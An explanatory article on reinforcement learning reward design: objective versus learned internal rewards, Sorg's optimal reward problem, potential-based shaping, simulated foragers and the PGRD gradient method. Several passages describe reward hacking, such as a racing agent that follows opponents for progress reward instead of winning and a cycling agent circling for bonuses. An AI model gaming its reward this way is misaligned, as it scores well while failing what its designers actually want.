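# Learned internal rewards and reward bonuses: how they diverge from the objective reward

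## Objective rewards, internal rewards and reward bonuses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. The designer usually writes one reward function and uses it both to train the agent and to judge it. But the designer can also judge the agent by one function, the objective reward, and build a different one, the internal reward, into the agent for it to learn from. An automatic search can choose the internal reward by trying candidates and keeping whatever raises the agent's score under the objective reward.

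Researchers have tried this with simulated animals, programs that play video games, and language models, usually because the agent is limited in some way. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, or has too little time to learn, may do badly when it pursues the task's own reward and better with a reward that compensates for the limitation. However, the measured score does not always rise, and a high score under the objective reward is not always what the designer wanted.

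### Agents, policies and returns

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, introduces Fish-or-Bait, a six-by-six grid world simple enough to illustrate all the terms in this section. The top right corner holds an endless supply of worms and the bottom right corner an endless supply of fish, with barriers to walk around. At each step the agent moves one square, picks up a worm or eats. It can eat worms on the spot, but it can eat a fish only if it has carried a worm there as bait. Eating a worm earns 0.04, eating a fish earns 1.0, and everything else earns nothing.

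The state is what the agent observes at a given moment: its square, its hunger and whether it holds a worm. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "stay in the worm corner and eat" or "carry worms to the fish". The return is the reward added up over time, here over a fixed number of steps called the horizon. Other tasks use the average reward per step, or a discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

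An agent can find a policy by planning, which means using a model of the environment to compare the rewards that different courses of action would bring. It can also learn from experience without a model, as Sorg's agent does in Fish-or-Bait. That agent keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each state, which estimate the discounted return from taking the action and acting well afterwards. After every step it moves one entry a tenth of the way towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best entry for the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability 0.1 it acts at random to explore. The agent learns to eat worms quickly, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, because the value of a fish has to spread back through the table square by square and a stray "eat" along the way destroys the bait.

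The designer adds up the numbers 0.04 and 1.0 at the end to measure how well the agent did, and also feeds them into the table at every step to guide the agent. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call these two uses evaluation and guidance, and observe that conventional reinforcement learning uses the objective reward for both. When a designer separates them, the objective reward R^O is used for evaluation and the internal reward R^I for guidance. The reward bonus is the difference between the two rewards, so R^I = R^O + bonus. The same run of behaviour then has both an objective return, the total the designer cares about, and an internal return, the total the agent tries to maximise.

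### The optimal reward problem

Which internal reward should the designer choose? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the question in evolutionary terms. A fitness function scores an animal's whole life, the animal learns from rewards that are fixed at birth, and the task is to find the inborn rewards that give the highest expected fitness. Sorg replaces natural selection with a designer and fitness with the objective return. The optimal reward problem is then

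R* = argmax over R in ℛ of E[ U^O(h) ], where h ~ ⟨A_R, M⟩.

Here ℛ is a set of candidate reward functions, M is the environment, and A_R is the agent A with R as its internal reward. The history h records what the agent observed and did, and U^O(h) is the objective return of that history. To solve the problem, the designer runs the agent with each candidate R, scores the resulting histories by R^O alone, regardless of how much internal return the agent collected, and keeps the candidate with the highest average score. This procedure has an inner loop, in which the agent plans or learns in pursuit of R, and an outer loop, in which the designer changes R and scores each change by the objective return.

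The formula includes both the agent and the environment, so the best reward depends on both. Sorg used brute force to search for the best reward in Fish-or-Bait for horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Each candidate reward consisted of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for all other steps. When the agent's life was too short to learn to fish, the best reward found was slightly positive for worms and zero for fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had no time to benefit from it, and the best reward was high for worms and strongly negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms.

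Sorg then kept the task the same and raised the share of the agent's actions that were random. The flip moved to longer horizons, because an agent that acts at random more often eats its bait more often and learns to fish more slowly. Two designers with the same grid and the same R^O could therefore need opposite internal rewards if their agents differ in how often they act at random.

Sorg compares this with an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about the fear of snakes. People can't always tell one kind of snake from another, and learning the difference by experience can be fatal. A general fear of snakes makes up for that weakness, but it would be a poor inborn reward for a creature that could identify every snake on sight.

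### Why the optimum cannot do worse, and when a designer can rely on that

J(R) is the agent's expected objective return when R guides it. If R^O is in ℛ, then J(R*) ≥ J(R^O), because R* maximises J over ℛ.

This completes the proof. Singh, Lewis and colleagues state the same consequence for fitness in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and Sorg notes that it holds even when the agent and designer add up their rewards in different ways. The result is so general because it almost restates the definition of "maximum", but that also makes it easy to rely on too much. Three more conditions must hold before a designer can apply it to a reward that a program has actually found.

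Sorg says that designers will not find R* in practice and must approximate it, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues call the search for the true optimum usually intractable. An approximate search is still safe if it tests R^O along with the other candidates and returns nothing that scores below it. Brute-force search meets that condition. A gradient method, such as the one in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), gradually improves a single reward and may settle on one that scores below R^O unless it started from R^O.

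The evaluation must also be exact, but a designer can only estimate the expectation J from a finite number of runs. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the reward with the highest estimate can still have a true score as much as 2δ below that of R^O, because it may be overestimated by δ and R^O underestimated by δ. Large candidate sets make this worse, since the top-ranked reward tends to be one that is good but was also overestimated by chance. Singh, Lewis and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates in one experiment. The obvious remedy is to evaluate the chosen reward again on fresh runs. In a later foraging experiment, Sorg searched with runs of 10,000 steps and then measured the chosen reward again over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

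Finally, the inequality applies only to the agent and environment used in the search. Sorg found a reward for an agent that lives for 25,000 steps. That reward is positive for worms and negative for fish, so an agent that uses it for 50,000 steps will stay in the worm corner long after fishing would have become worthwhile. An agent given the objective reward plus a suitable constant goes fishing at that horizon and would almost certainly earn more objective reward. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which is about J for a life of 25,000 steps.

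The inequality also leaves out the computation needed to search for a better reward. Bratman and colleagues use the term weak mitigation when a better reward than R^O exists, however anyone finds it. Strong mitigation is stricter because it requires that, under a fixed limit on computation, an agent that uses part of its computation to look for a good reward does better than one that uses all of it to pursue R^O. Weak mitigation may be enough for a designer who will use the reward many times, since the search doesn't have to be repeated for each use.

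An unlimited agent that pursues R^O already achieves the highest objective return that any behaviour could achieve in its environment. No internal reward can raise that return, and by the inequality above the best internal reward does at least as well as R^O, so J(R*) = J(R^O). *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) offered this as a conjecture. Sorg's thesis states it as fact, which is correct because it follows from the definition of "unlimited". Any gain must therefore come from the agent being bounded, that is, limited in its planning depth, memory, model, data or learning algorithm, and experiments with simulated foragers have found such gains. These limits are relative to the environment, so a modest planner can be unlimited on a small enough grid.

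### Potential-based shaping

Designers added bonuses to rewards long before anyone stated the optimal reward problem, mostly to speed up learning. But an agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of doing what the bonus was meant to encourage. Suppose the designer of Fish-or-Bait wants to encourage fishing and adds a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent picks up a worm. An agent that repeatedly picks up a worm and eats it gets 0.54 every two steps, or 0.27 per step. A fishing trip takes at least twelve steps (five moves each way, a pick-up and a meal) and brings 1.5, which is at most 0.125 per step. So the best policy under the new reward never fishes, and its objective return is 0.02 per step, half of what the agent would get by eating worms without picking them up first.

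Sorg recounts a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave the agent a small bonus for moving toward the goal but no matching penalty for moving away, and it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a form of bonus that cannot go wrong in this way. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives it as follows. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for a move from s to s′ the bonus

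F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

with γ the agent's discount factor. Progress towards a state of high potential earns a bonus, and leaving that state costs the bonus back.

In Fish-or-Bait, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds a worm and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up a worm now pays 0.495. Eating it on the next step costs 0.5, which discounts to 0.495, and the loop nets exactly nothing. The same happens along any path. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

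[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …,

in which every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

For the bonuses to cancel, the potential must be zero in the state where an episode ends, even when the designer merely cuts the episode off after a set number of steps, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Otherwise an agent holding a worm at the end keeps the bonus for it. They also restate the converse half of the 1999 theorem, which says that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing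 about the task's rewards and dynamics. Bonuses for novelty or surprise generally don't have this form, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes them as known to alter the optimal policy.

The theorem protects only the optimal policy, which a bounded agent may never get near. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning and the usual ways of choosing actions, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values and giving no bonus. Those initial values can help or hinder learning. Müller and Kudenko tested the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned fast when all Q-values started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps, although the optimal policy was the same in every case.

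The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a given agent to collect the most objective return. Unlike potential-based shaping, it allows that reward to change the optimal policy. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward Sorg found for a life of 20,000 steps punishes fishing, even though fishing is the better policy in the long run. No potential-based bonus could make fishing the worse policy. Sorg reports that for some agents the best potential-based reward is not the best reward available. However, R* has to be found anew for each agent, whereas the shaping theorem holds for all agents.

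### Two gaps

The gap discussed so far is between internal reward and objective reward. The designer creates this gap deliberately and can measure it, because both functions are written down and both returns can be computed from the same history. In Fish-or-Bait, this is the only gap, because nobody wants anything from that world beyond its objective rewards of 0.04 and 1.0.

In most applications, the objective reward also differs from the intended goal, which is what the designer really wants. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing. It may well drive on the shoulder, because its designer forgot to rule that out. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes Sony AI's agent for the racing video game Gran Turismo. The developers rewarded the agent for its progress around the track. When it was behind a sufficiently fast opponent,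 it learned to follow rather than try to win, because following earned progress without risking a collision. They saw this by watching it race, and added a reward for passing.

This behaviour, which scores highly on a reward but fails the goal the reward was meant to express, is called reward hacking. An outer loop does not prevent it if the loop scores candidates by the faulty reward. If Sony's developers had searched for internal rewards and kept the one that produced the most progress, they could have selected a reward that made the agent a more patient follower. Sorg sets this problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. The inequality J(R*) ≥ J(R^O) also leaves it aside, because it compares only objective return.

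## Simulated foragers that score higher with a different reward

Sorg and colleagues tested whether an internal reward can make up for an agent's limits. They built several limited agents, most of them simulated birds that look for worms, and searched for the reward that gave each agent its highest score. They chose a few features for the reward by hand, such as whether the bird had just eaten, and the search set the weight on each. The birds ate more with these rewards than with the objective reward, in some cases many times more.

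### A bird that cannot plan far enough

The first bird lives on a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor, open only on the left. One worm lies at the right-hand end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 when the bird eats a worm and 0 otherwise, and the objective return is the average reward per step.

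This bird can see where the worm is, but it plans only d steps ahead. The longest trip from one worm to the next takes six moves and a seventh step to eat, and the reward arrives on the eighth. A bird with d = 8 can therefore always find the best route. With a smaller d, the worm is sometimes out of range. Every action then has a planned value of zero, so the bird moves at random until it gets close enough.

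Sorg and colleagues let the search add a feature for recency, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action that the bird repeats at once earns 0, one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9, and one it has not taken for a very long time earns almost 1. The internal reward is

R^I = β_O · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c).

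If β_c is positive, a bird with no worm in range prefers moves it hasn't made lately. It therefore goes through the corridors one after another, whereas a bird moving at random would keep turning back.

The search found separate weights for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the objective reward already produces the best possible behaviour, so no internal reward improved on it. At the depths in between, the bird ate considerably more with the internal reward. At some of these depths, switching to the internal reward increased the amount eaten at least as much as planning two steps further with the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit, with the largest gain for agents that can make use of a reward but are too limited to behave optimally with the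 objective one.

### A bird that cannot see the worm

The second bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it notices the worm only when they share a square. It also plans as if its current observation were the complete state of the world, so it ignores which corridors it has already checked. Sorg and colleagues measured how many worms it ate with different rewards and compared it with two other birds.

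| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The unbounded agent keeps track of the corridors it has visited since its last meal and plans accordingly. Its score matches the score expected of a bird that always goes to the nearest unchecked corridor.

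The bird with the objective reward does far worse than chance because its model of the world is wrong. The model records how often a worm turned up after each move. Once the bird has found a worm at the end of a corridor, the model predicts some chance of another there, although none can appear until the bird has eaten somewhere else. The bird keeps trying the same place because this predicted chance shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero. The model also predicts that an action the bird has never tried would change nothing, so the bird never prefers an untried action to another visit to the old spot. Singh and colleagues ran the same bird for lives of 10,000 steps, and it ate an average of 1.086 worms per life.

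The more than 8,000-fold improvement is misleading on its own, because almost any source of variety would have helped a bird that eats 700 times less than a random one. The other two rows of the table give better comparisons. The bird with the best internal reward ate about 12 times as much as the random bird and 65 per cent as much as the unbounded agent.

Sorg and colleagues want to show that a better reward improves on the best agent a designer could build within given limits. Finding that agent is intractable, so they compare their agent with a conventional one whose settings, other than the reward, they chose themselves. In all these experiments, better settings might have produced part of the measured gain without a different reward.

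The best weights found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change what this bird does. If the weights are rescaled so that a worm is worth 1, as it is under the objective reward, the reward bonus is up to 6.7 per step. It has to be large because it competes with the model's false prediction of a worm nearby. A potential-based bonus could not stop the bird from getting stuck, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bird gets stuck by following the policy that is best according to its model.

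Singh and colleagues report the same weights for lives of 10,000 steps, but their bird ate 408.7 worms, or 0.041 per step, little more than half the rate that Sorg and colleagues measured over 200,000 steps. Neither paper comments on the difference. The bird may keep improving well after its first 10,000 steps.

### More internal reward, fewer worms

Neither paper calculates how much of the bird's internal return comes from eating, but it can be calculated from the published figures. At 0.0745 worms per step, eating adds 0.147 × 0.0745 ≈ 0.011 per step, while recency can add up to 0.989. Almost all the internal reward therefore comes from variety, and a bird that stopped eating could make up the loss by varying its movements slightly more.

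A bird that never eats can earn more internal reward than a perfect forager. If a bird keeps using N different combinations of state and action, the average gap between repeats is N steps, so its average recency is at most 1 − 1/N. A perfect forager always takes direct routes between the corridor ends, which requires only 22 combinations. Per step, it earns at most 0.989 × (1 − 1/22) ≈ 0.944 from recency and 0.147 × 0.1153 ≈ 0.017 from worms, for a total of at most 0.961.

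A bird that never eats the worm has 44 combinations of square and action: five actions on each of the eight other squares and four moves on the worm's square. Every step from one square to another has a matching step back, so the bird can cycle through all 44 in a fixed order. It repeats each combination once every 44 steps, so although it starves, it earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/44) ≈ 0.967 per step.

The real bird isn't a good enough planner to do this. Sorg points out that the recency bonus depends on the bird's history, which its plans ignore. At each step the bird plans as if the current bonus for every action would last forever. It heads for an action it has neglected, but the bonus for that action drops to nothing once the bird takes it, so the bird plans again and heads for another. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting sweep through the grid to a depth-first search, which follows each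 branch to its end before trying the next. The bird comes across worms on the way, and eating one brings an extra reward of 0.147.

A stronger planner could foresee how each move would change later bonuses. Given the same reward, it might find something like the 44-step circuit and wander for variety, eating less than the weaker bird, though nobody has reported trying this. The best reward is defined for a particular agent, and here it depends on a specific mistake in that agent's planning.

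### Rewards that carry over to another world

The third and fourth experiments use a bird whose model is wrong in only one part of its world. The bird predicts its location, the worm's location and its own hunger separately, which keeps the model small. In the Dark Room world, the worm is at the top right or the bottom right, and the direct route between these two places passes through two dark squares that the bird can't tell apart. With the objective reward, the bird repeatedly enters the dark squares and comes out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

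In the Windy world, a fan on the direct route blows the bird away from the worm. On the fan's square, a move fails 95 per cent of the time. The bird's model cannot represent a wind that depends on where the worm is, so with the objective reward the bird tries to move through the wind. In both worlds it would do better to walk the long way round.

The search could assign weights to three features: eating, novelty and model error. The novelty feature is large for actions the bird has seldom taken and shrinks as the bird gains experience. The model-error feature averages the model's recent prediction errors for each kind of move and squares the result. Moves in these worlds fail at random one time in ten, but errors from these failures tend to cancel out in the average, while errors from a wrong model persist. The search found a large negative weight for model error in both worlds, so the birds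 avoided places where their predictions kept failing. It also found a small positive weight for novelty. Every bird's model is poor at first, and without some reward for trying unfamiliar actions, the bird might never improve it.

Sorg and colleagues then swapped the rewards, giving each bird the one found for the other world. They also tried a single reward with rounded weights in both worlds. Scores are in worms per step.

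| Reward | Weights on eating, model error, novelty | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best bird that takes the long way | none | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

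In Dark Room, a reward found in another environment did as well as the one found in Dark Room itself, within the margin of error. In Windy, the bird ate about 3 per cent fewer worms with the transferred reward than with the one found there, but still more than twice as many as with the objective reward. The rewards transfer because they depend on the bird's prediction errors, not on features of the map. A reward for staying away from the middle of the grid would have been useless in Windy, where the fan is at the bottom.

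Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. It covers two worlds with the same bird and the same kind of trap, and in both the bird can go around the trap. If the only path to the worm led through a badly modelled square, the penalty on model error could keep the bird from eating at all.

They built these worlds to expose the weaknesses they wanted to correct, which makes success more likely. Their last experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem in which the agent has to swing the tip of a simulated two-link arm above a line, using a motor at only one joint. The objective reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The agent is a Q-learner that divides each angle and speed into k bins, so it treats similar positions alike. The search could add a bonus for the tip's height, h, which runs from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5.

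The best internal reward found was roughly h − 0.1. With it, the arm finished 50 attempts in fewer steps than with the objective reward for every value of k tested except the coarsest, k = 2. For many values of k, changing the reward also helped more than changing k, which partly addresses the concern that better settings could have produced the same gain.

Here too, an agent would collect more internal reward by never finishing the task, if it could hold the tip just under the line. Each step there gives almost 0.4, and the reward stops when the arm succeeds. Sorg and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the arm may be unable to hold that position.

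### Fitness and inborn rewards

Singh and colleagues use the optimal reward problem to explain why animals find some activities rewarding that do not directly help them survive or reproduce. They conclude that the reward for exploring is probably inborn. Clark Hull, a psychologist of the 1940s, held instead that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting those needs, so a monkey is curious because curiosity has led to food. Hull's view does not easily explain why monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, or why hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat. Children also explore soon after birth, before they have had time to learn such an association.

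In Singh and colleagues' evolutionary interpretation, natural selection acts as the outer loop and favours any inborn reward that increases fitness, even if the rewarded activity is only distantly related to fitness. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels, that a creature would do best to value only its number of descendants if it fully understood how the world works. Without that understanding, it can do better by also valuing intermediate steps, such as eating and having sex.

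The experiment uses a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step, the only time the agent can eat. The food then escapes, and the box stays open until it closes by chance. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in the first half of its life can raise its fitness directly.

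The best reward found for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 the rest of the time, so the agent lost the least reward by opening boxes, even empty ones. It learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and when food appeared it began eating at almost its full rate. An agent whose reward depended only on eating still had to discover that opening a box leads to food. Singh and colleagues gave each reward the best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse set of options, so poor settings are less likely to explain the gap here than in the experiment with the blind bird.

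These simulations show that selection on fitness alone could produce a taste for play, but not that evolution worked this way, because the program tested a fixed list of rewards and didn't simulate reproduction or mutation.

Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best reward did, but those agents did not take the time to eat. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues describe a similar world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and drinking adds nothing to fitness. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst. But the penalty worked only within a narrow range, and the best value was 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Other rewards made agents so keen to avoid thirst that they spent more time free of it than the best-fed agent did, but ate too little.

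In Fish-or-Bait, where the best reward changes with the length of the agent's life, the best internal reward led the agent to live on fish in lives of 26,000 steps or more. Sorg compared this with the objective reward plus a constant, choosing the best constant for each length of life. Adding a constant can change how the agent explores, but fish are always worth more than worms. With the added constant, the agent switched to fish only once lives reached about 40,000 steps.

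The agent with the internal reward switched to fishing earlier because that reward strongly penalized eating worms, which made the agent less likely to eat its bait while learning to fish. In lives shorter than 26,000 steps, the two agents scored almost the same because both ate worms. In lives longer than 40,000 steps, the agent with the internal reward kept a lead of about 450, the value of 450 fish. The lead came from starting to fish earlier, so it stopped growing once both agents had learned to fish.

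## Learning the internal reward by gradient ascent on the objective return

The search for the foraging birds' rewards ran at least one whole life for each candidate reward and kept the best. This works when the reward has two or three weights. But Sorg also considers a reward with 324 weights, one for every combination of observation and action in the small foraging grid. Trying every combination of just two values per weight would take at least 2³²⁴ lives.

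Sorg and colleagues therefore developed Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which adjusts all the weights slightly after every step of a single life. Like other policy gradient methods, PGRD estimates from experience how the return changes with the agent's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to increase it. Here the parameters are the weights of the internal reward, and the return is the objective return.

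### From reward weights to actions

The agent has a current observation o and an internal state i, which records whatever parts of its history the reward needs, such as when it last visited each square. The internal reward for an action a is a weighted sum of features:

R^I(i, o, a) = θ₁φ₁(i, o, a) + θ₂φ₂(i, o, a) + …

If the first feature is the objective reward, setting its weight to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives R^I = R^O. Non-zero weights on the other features add a reward bonus.

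The agent plans d steps ahead with a model T, where T(o′ | o, a) is the predicted probability of observing o′ after taking action a in o. It works out a value for each action as follows (leaving out i, which stays fixed during planning):

Q₀(o, a) = R^I(o, a)

Q_d(o, a) = R^I(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

An agent with depth 0 ignores the model and considers only the immediate internal reward.

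If the agent always took the action with the highest value, a small change in the weights would usually leave its behaviour unchanged, and there would be no slope to climb. PGRD's agents therefore choose at random, with the softmax probabilities

μ(a) = exp(τQ_d(o, a)) / Σ_b exp(τQ_d(o, b)).

Sorg and colleagues call τ the temperature, although in this formula a higher τ makes the choice less random.

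### The gradient in two parts

After each action a, the agent receives the objective reward r and makes two updates:

z ← ξz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(r·z − λθ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to each weight, so ∇μ(a)/μ(a) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. z is a running total of these directions, in which the contributions of older actions shrink by a factor ξ at each step. When an objective reward arrives, the weights move to make the recent actions more likely. The step size is α, and the term λθ pulls all the weights towards zero. The internal reward that the agent collected affects the update only through the actions it led the agent to choose, and is not itself a term in the update.

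The rule combines the gradient of the objective return with respect to the policy and the gradient of the policy with respect to the reward weights. Standard policy gradient methods give the first. If a run of behaviour x has probability p(x) and return U(x), the gradient of the expected return is the average of U(x)·∇log p(x). The course notes *Policy Gradients* explain that following this gradient makes high-return runs more likely and low-return runs less likely. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the weights, so they drop out, leaving only terms of the form ∇μ(a)/μ(a), which the agent can calculate.

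An agent whose experience is one continuous run can't wait for the run to end before updating its reward. PGRD therefore builds on *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, in which Baxter and Bartlett estimate an approximate gradient from a single stretch of experience. Their method's only free parameter, the fading factor, affects the bias of the estimate.

The second gradient has to pass through the planner. For the softmax it is

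∇μ(a)/μ(a) = τ[∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b μ(b)∇Q_d(o, b)].

The 2010 paper prints this formula without the weights μ(b), and Sorg's thesis corrects it. The gradient of the planned value follows from a recursion,

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R^I(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*),

where b* is the action that the planner rates highest in o′, and ∇Q₀ = ∇R^I. This has the same form as planning itself, so the agent can do both calculations together, at a cost that grows in proportion to the number of weights. Since R^I is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to a weight is just the matching feature. ∇Q_d is therefore the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to meet if it takes action a and then follows its plan.

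Suppose a bird's plan for going left has a total recency of 2.5, the average over all its actions is 1.8, and τ is 1. The entry for the recency weight is then 0.7. If going left immediately earns the bird a worm, a step size of 0.01 raises the recency weight by 0.007. If no worm turns up before z fades, the weight does not change.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that PGRD works only with agents that choose actions by looking ahead, because the gradient has to pass through a planner.

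### A bonus that never stops growing

The simplest case has one step and two actions, with objective rewards of 1 and 0. The agent has depth 0 and temperature 1, and the only weight it can change is a bonus b on the good action. It takes the good action with probability

p = e^(1+b) / (e^(1+b) + 1),

which is 0.731 when b is 0. The expected objective return is also p, and its derivative with respect to b is p(1 − p) = 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ 0.197.

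The update computed from experience gives the same number on average. With probability 0.731, the agent takes the good action and receives r = 1, and the update changes b by 0.269α. Otherwise r = 0 and b doesn't change. The average change is therefore 0.731 × 0.269α ≈ 0.197α.

The objective reward already ranks the two actions correctly, but the bonus b still grows because a larger reward gap makes the softmax choose the good action more often. At b = 1, the probability of choosing the good action is 0.881 and the gradient is 0.105. At b = 4, they are 0.993 and 0.007. The gradient never reaches zero, so the bonus never converges. A large learned bonus therefore doesn't show that the objective reward was misleading, since it may only compensate for randomness in how the agent chooses. Multiplying the objective reward by a constant greater than 1 would have the same effect.

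Either a pull towards zero or a cap is therefore needed to stop the bonus growing. With the pull towards zero, the bonus settles where p(1 − p) = λb. For λ = 0.01, b is about 2.6 and the agent takes the good action 97 per cent of the time. For λ = 0.1, b is about 1 and the figure is 88 per cent. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a cap in a related problem, where the designer repeatedly adjusts the reward to steer a learner towards a target policy. In the solution, the reward is −R_max for the action to discourage and +R_max for the others. These are the two ends of the allowed range, and without R_max there would be no best reward.

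Sorg and colleagues set λ to 0 and τ to 100, and limited both the weights and the reward to between −1 and 1. At this τ, an agent choosing between two actions whose planned values differ by 0.1 takes the one with the higher planned value 99.995 per cent of the time. Little of the improvement in their experiments can therefore have come from making the agent choose more reliably between actions that the objective reward already ranked correctly.

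### Where the climb can end

Sorg and colleagues prove that PGRD converges under certain conditions. The model must be fixed, the agent's behaviour must settle into a single long-run pattern for any given weights, and λ must be positive. The step sizes must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The weights then converge, with probability 1, to the set of stable equilibrium points of

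dθ/dt = ∇̃J(θ) − λθ,

where J(θ) is the expected objective return and ∇̃J is the approximate gradient that the fading total produces. The approximation is close when ξ is near 1. Such a point is typically a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the weights improves the return, although a large change might.

For an example of a poor local optimum, suppose that three actions earn objective rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1, and that the designer's only feature has values −1, 0 and 1 for these actions. At temperature 1 and depth 0, a weight of −1 gives an expected return of 0.489. Lowering the weight raises the return and raising it slightly lowers the return, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the weight and the return approaches 0.6. If the weight had started at 0, the return would have approached 1. The method scores every step by the objective reward and improves the return from 0.489 to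 nearly 0.6, but it still misses 40 per cent of the available return.

Giving each action its own weight removes the trap. The third action then always earns more than the agent's average, so its weight keeps rising until the agent favors that action. But separate weights become impractical as the number of observations grows.

Pulling the weights towards zero can also reduce the objective return, even when the agent starts from R^O. If the gradient were exact and the steps tiny, the method would climb J(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. An agent that starts from R^O with one weight of 1 and the rest at zero could then lose up to λ/2 of objective return as its weights shrink.

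The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they used λ = 0 and a constant step size, and in some of them the agent was still learning its model.

### Birds that learn their reward while foraging

Three of the four experiments use the grid with three dead-end corridors, slightly changed so that moves fail one time in ten and eating is rewarded immediately. Planning six steps ahead is now enough. Sorg and colleagues compared PGRD with the same agent at α = 0, which never changes its internal reward.

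In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm and learned a correct model as it acted. PGRD learned the internal reward with two sets of features, starting from the objective reward in both cases. With the first set, a full table of 324 weights, it approached the best possible return at every planning depth within 5,000 steps. The second set had only four features: the objective reward, a constant, the time since the bird last visited its current square and the time since it last took the same action there. With these, birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached near-optimal return sooner than birds with the full table, but birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead levelled off short of the optimum.

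The features explain part of this shortfall. At depth 0 the bird compares only immediate rewards. The time since it last visited its current square is the same for every action, so that feature cancels out of the softmax and its weight cannot affect behaviour. A bird that looks one step ahead can compare the squares next to it. So how much a reward can improve an agent depends on whether the planner can use the features.

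The second experiment gave the bird a fixed, wrong model with no walls between the corridors. In theory, a good enough reward can overcome any model. Suppose C(o, a) are scores that would make a depth-0 agent behave as the designer wants. An agent that plans without limit will act on the same scores if its reward is

R^I(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b C(o′, b),

because the subtracted term is exactly what the planner will add back. This proves that the reward exists, but not that gradient ascent will find it. In the experiment it did: birds with the full table reached the optimum at every depth, but they took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planners were slower, and the depth-0 bird, which ignores the model, was the fastest.

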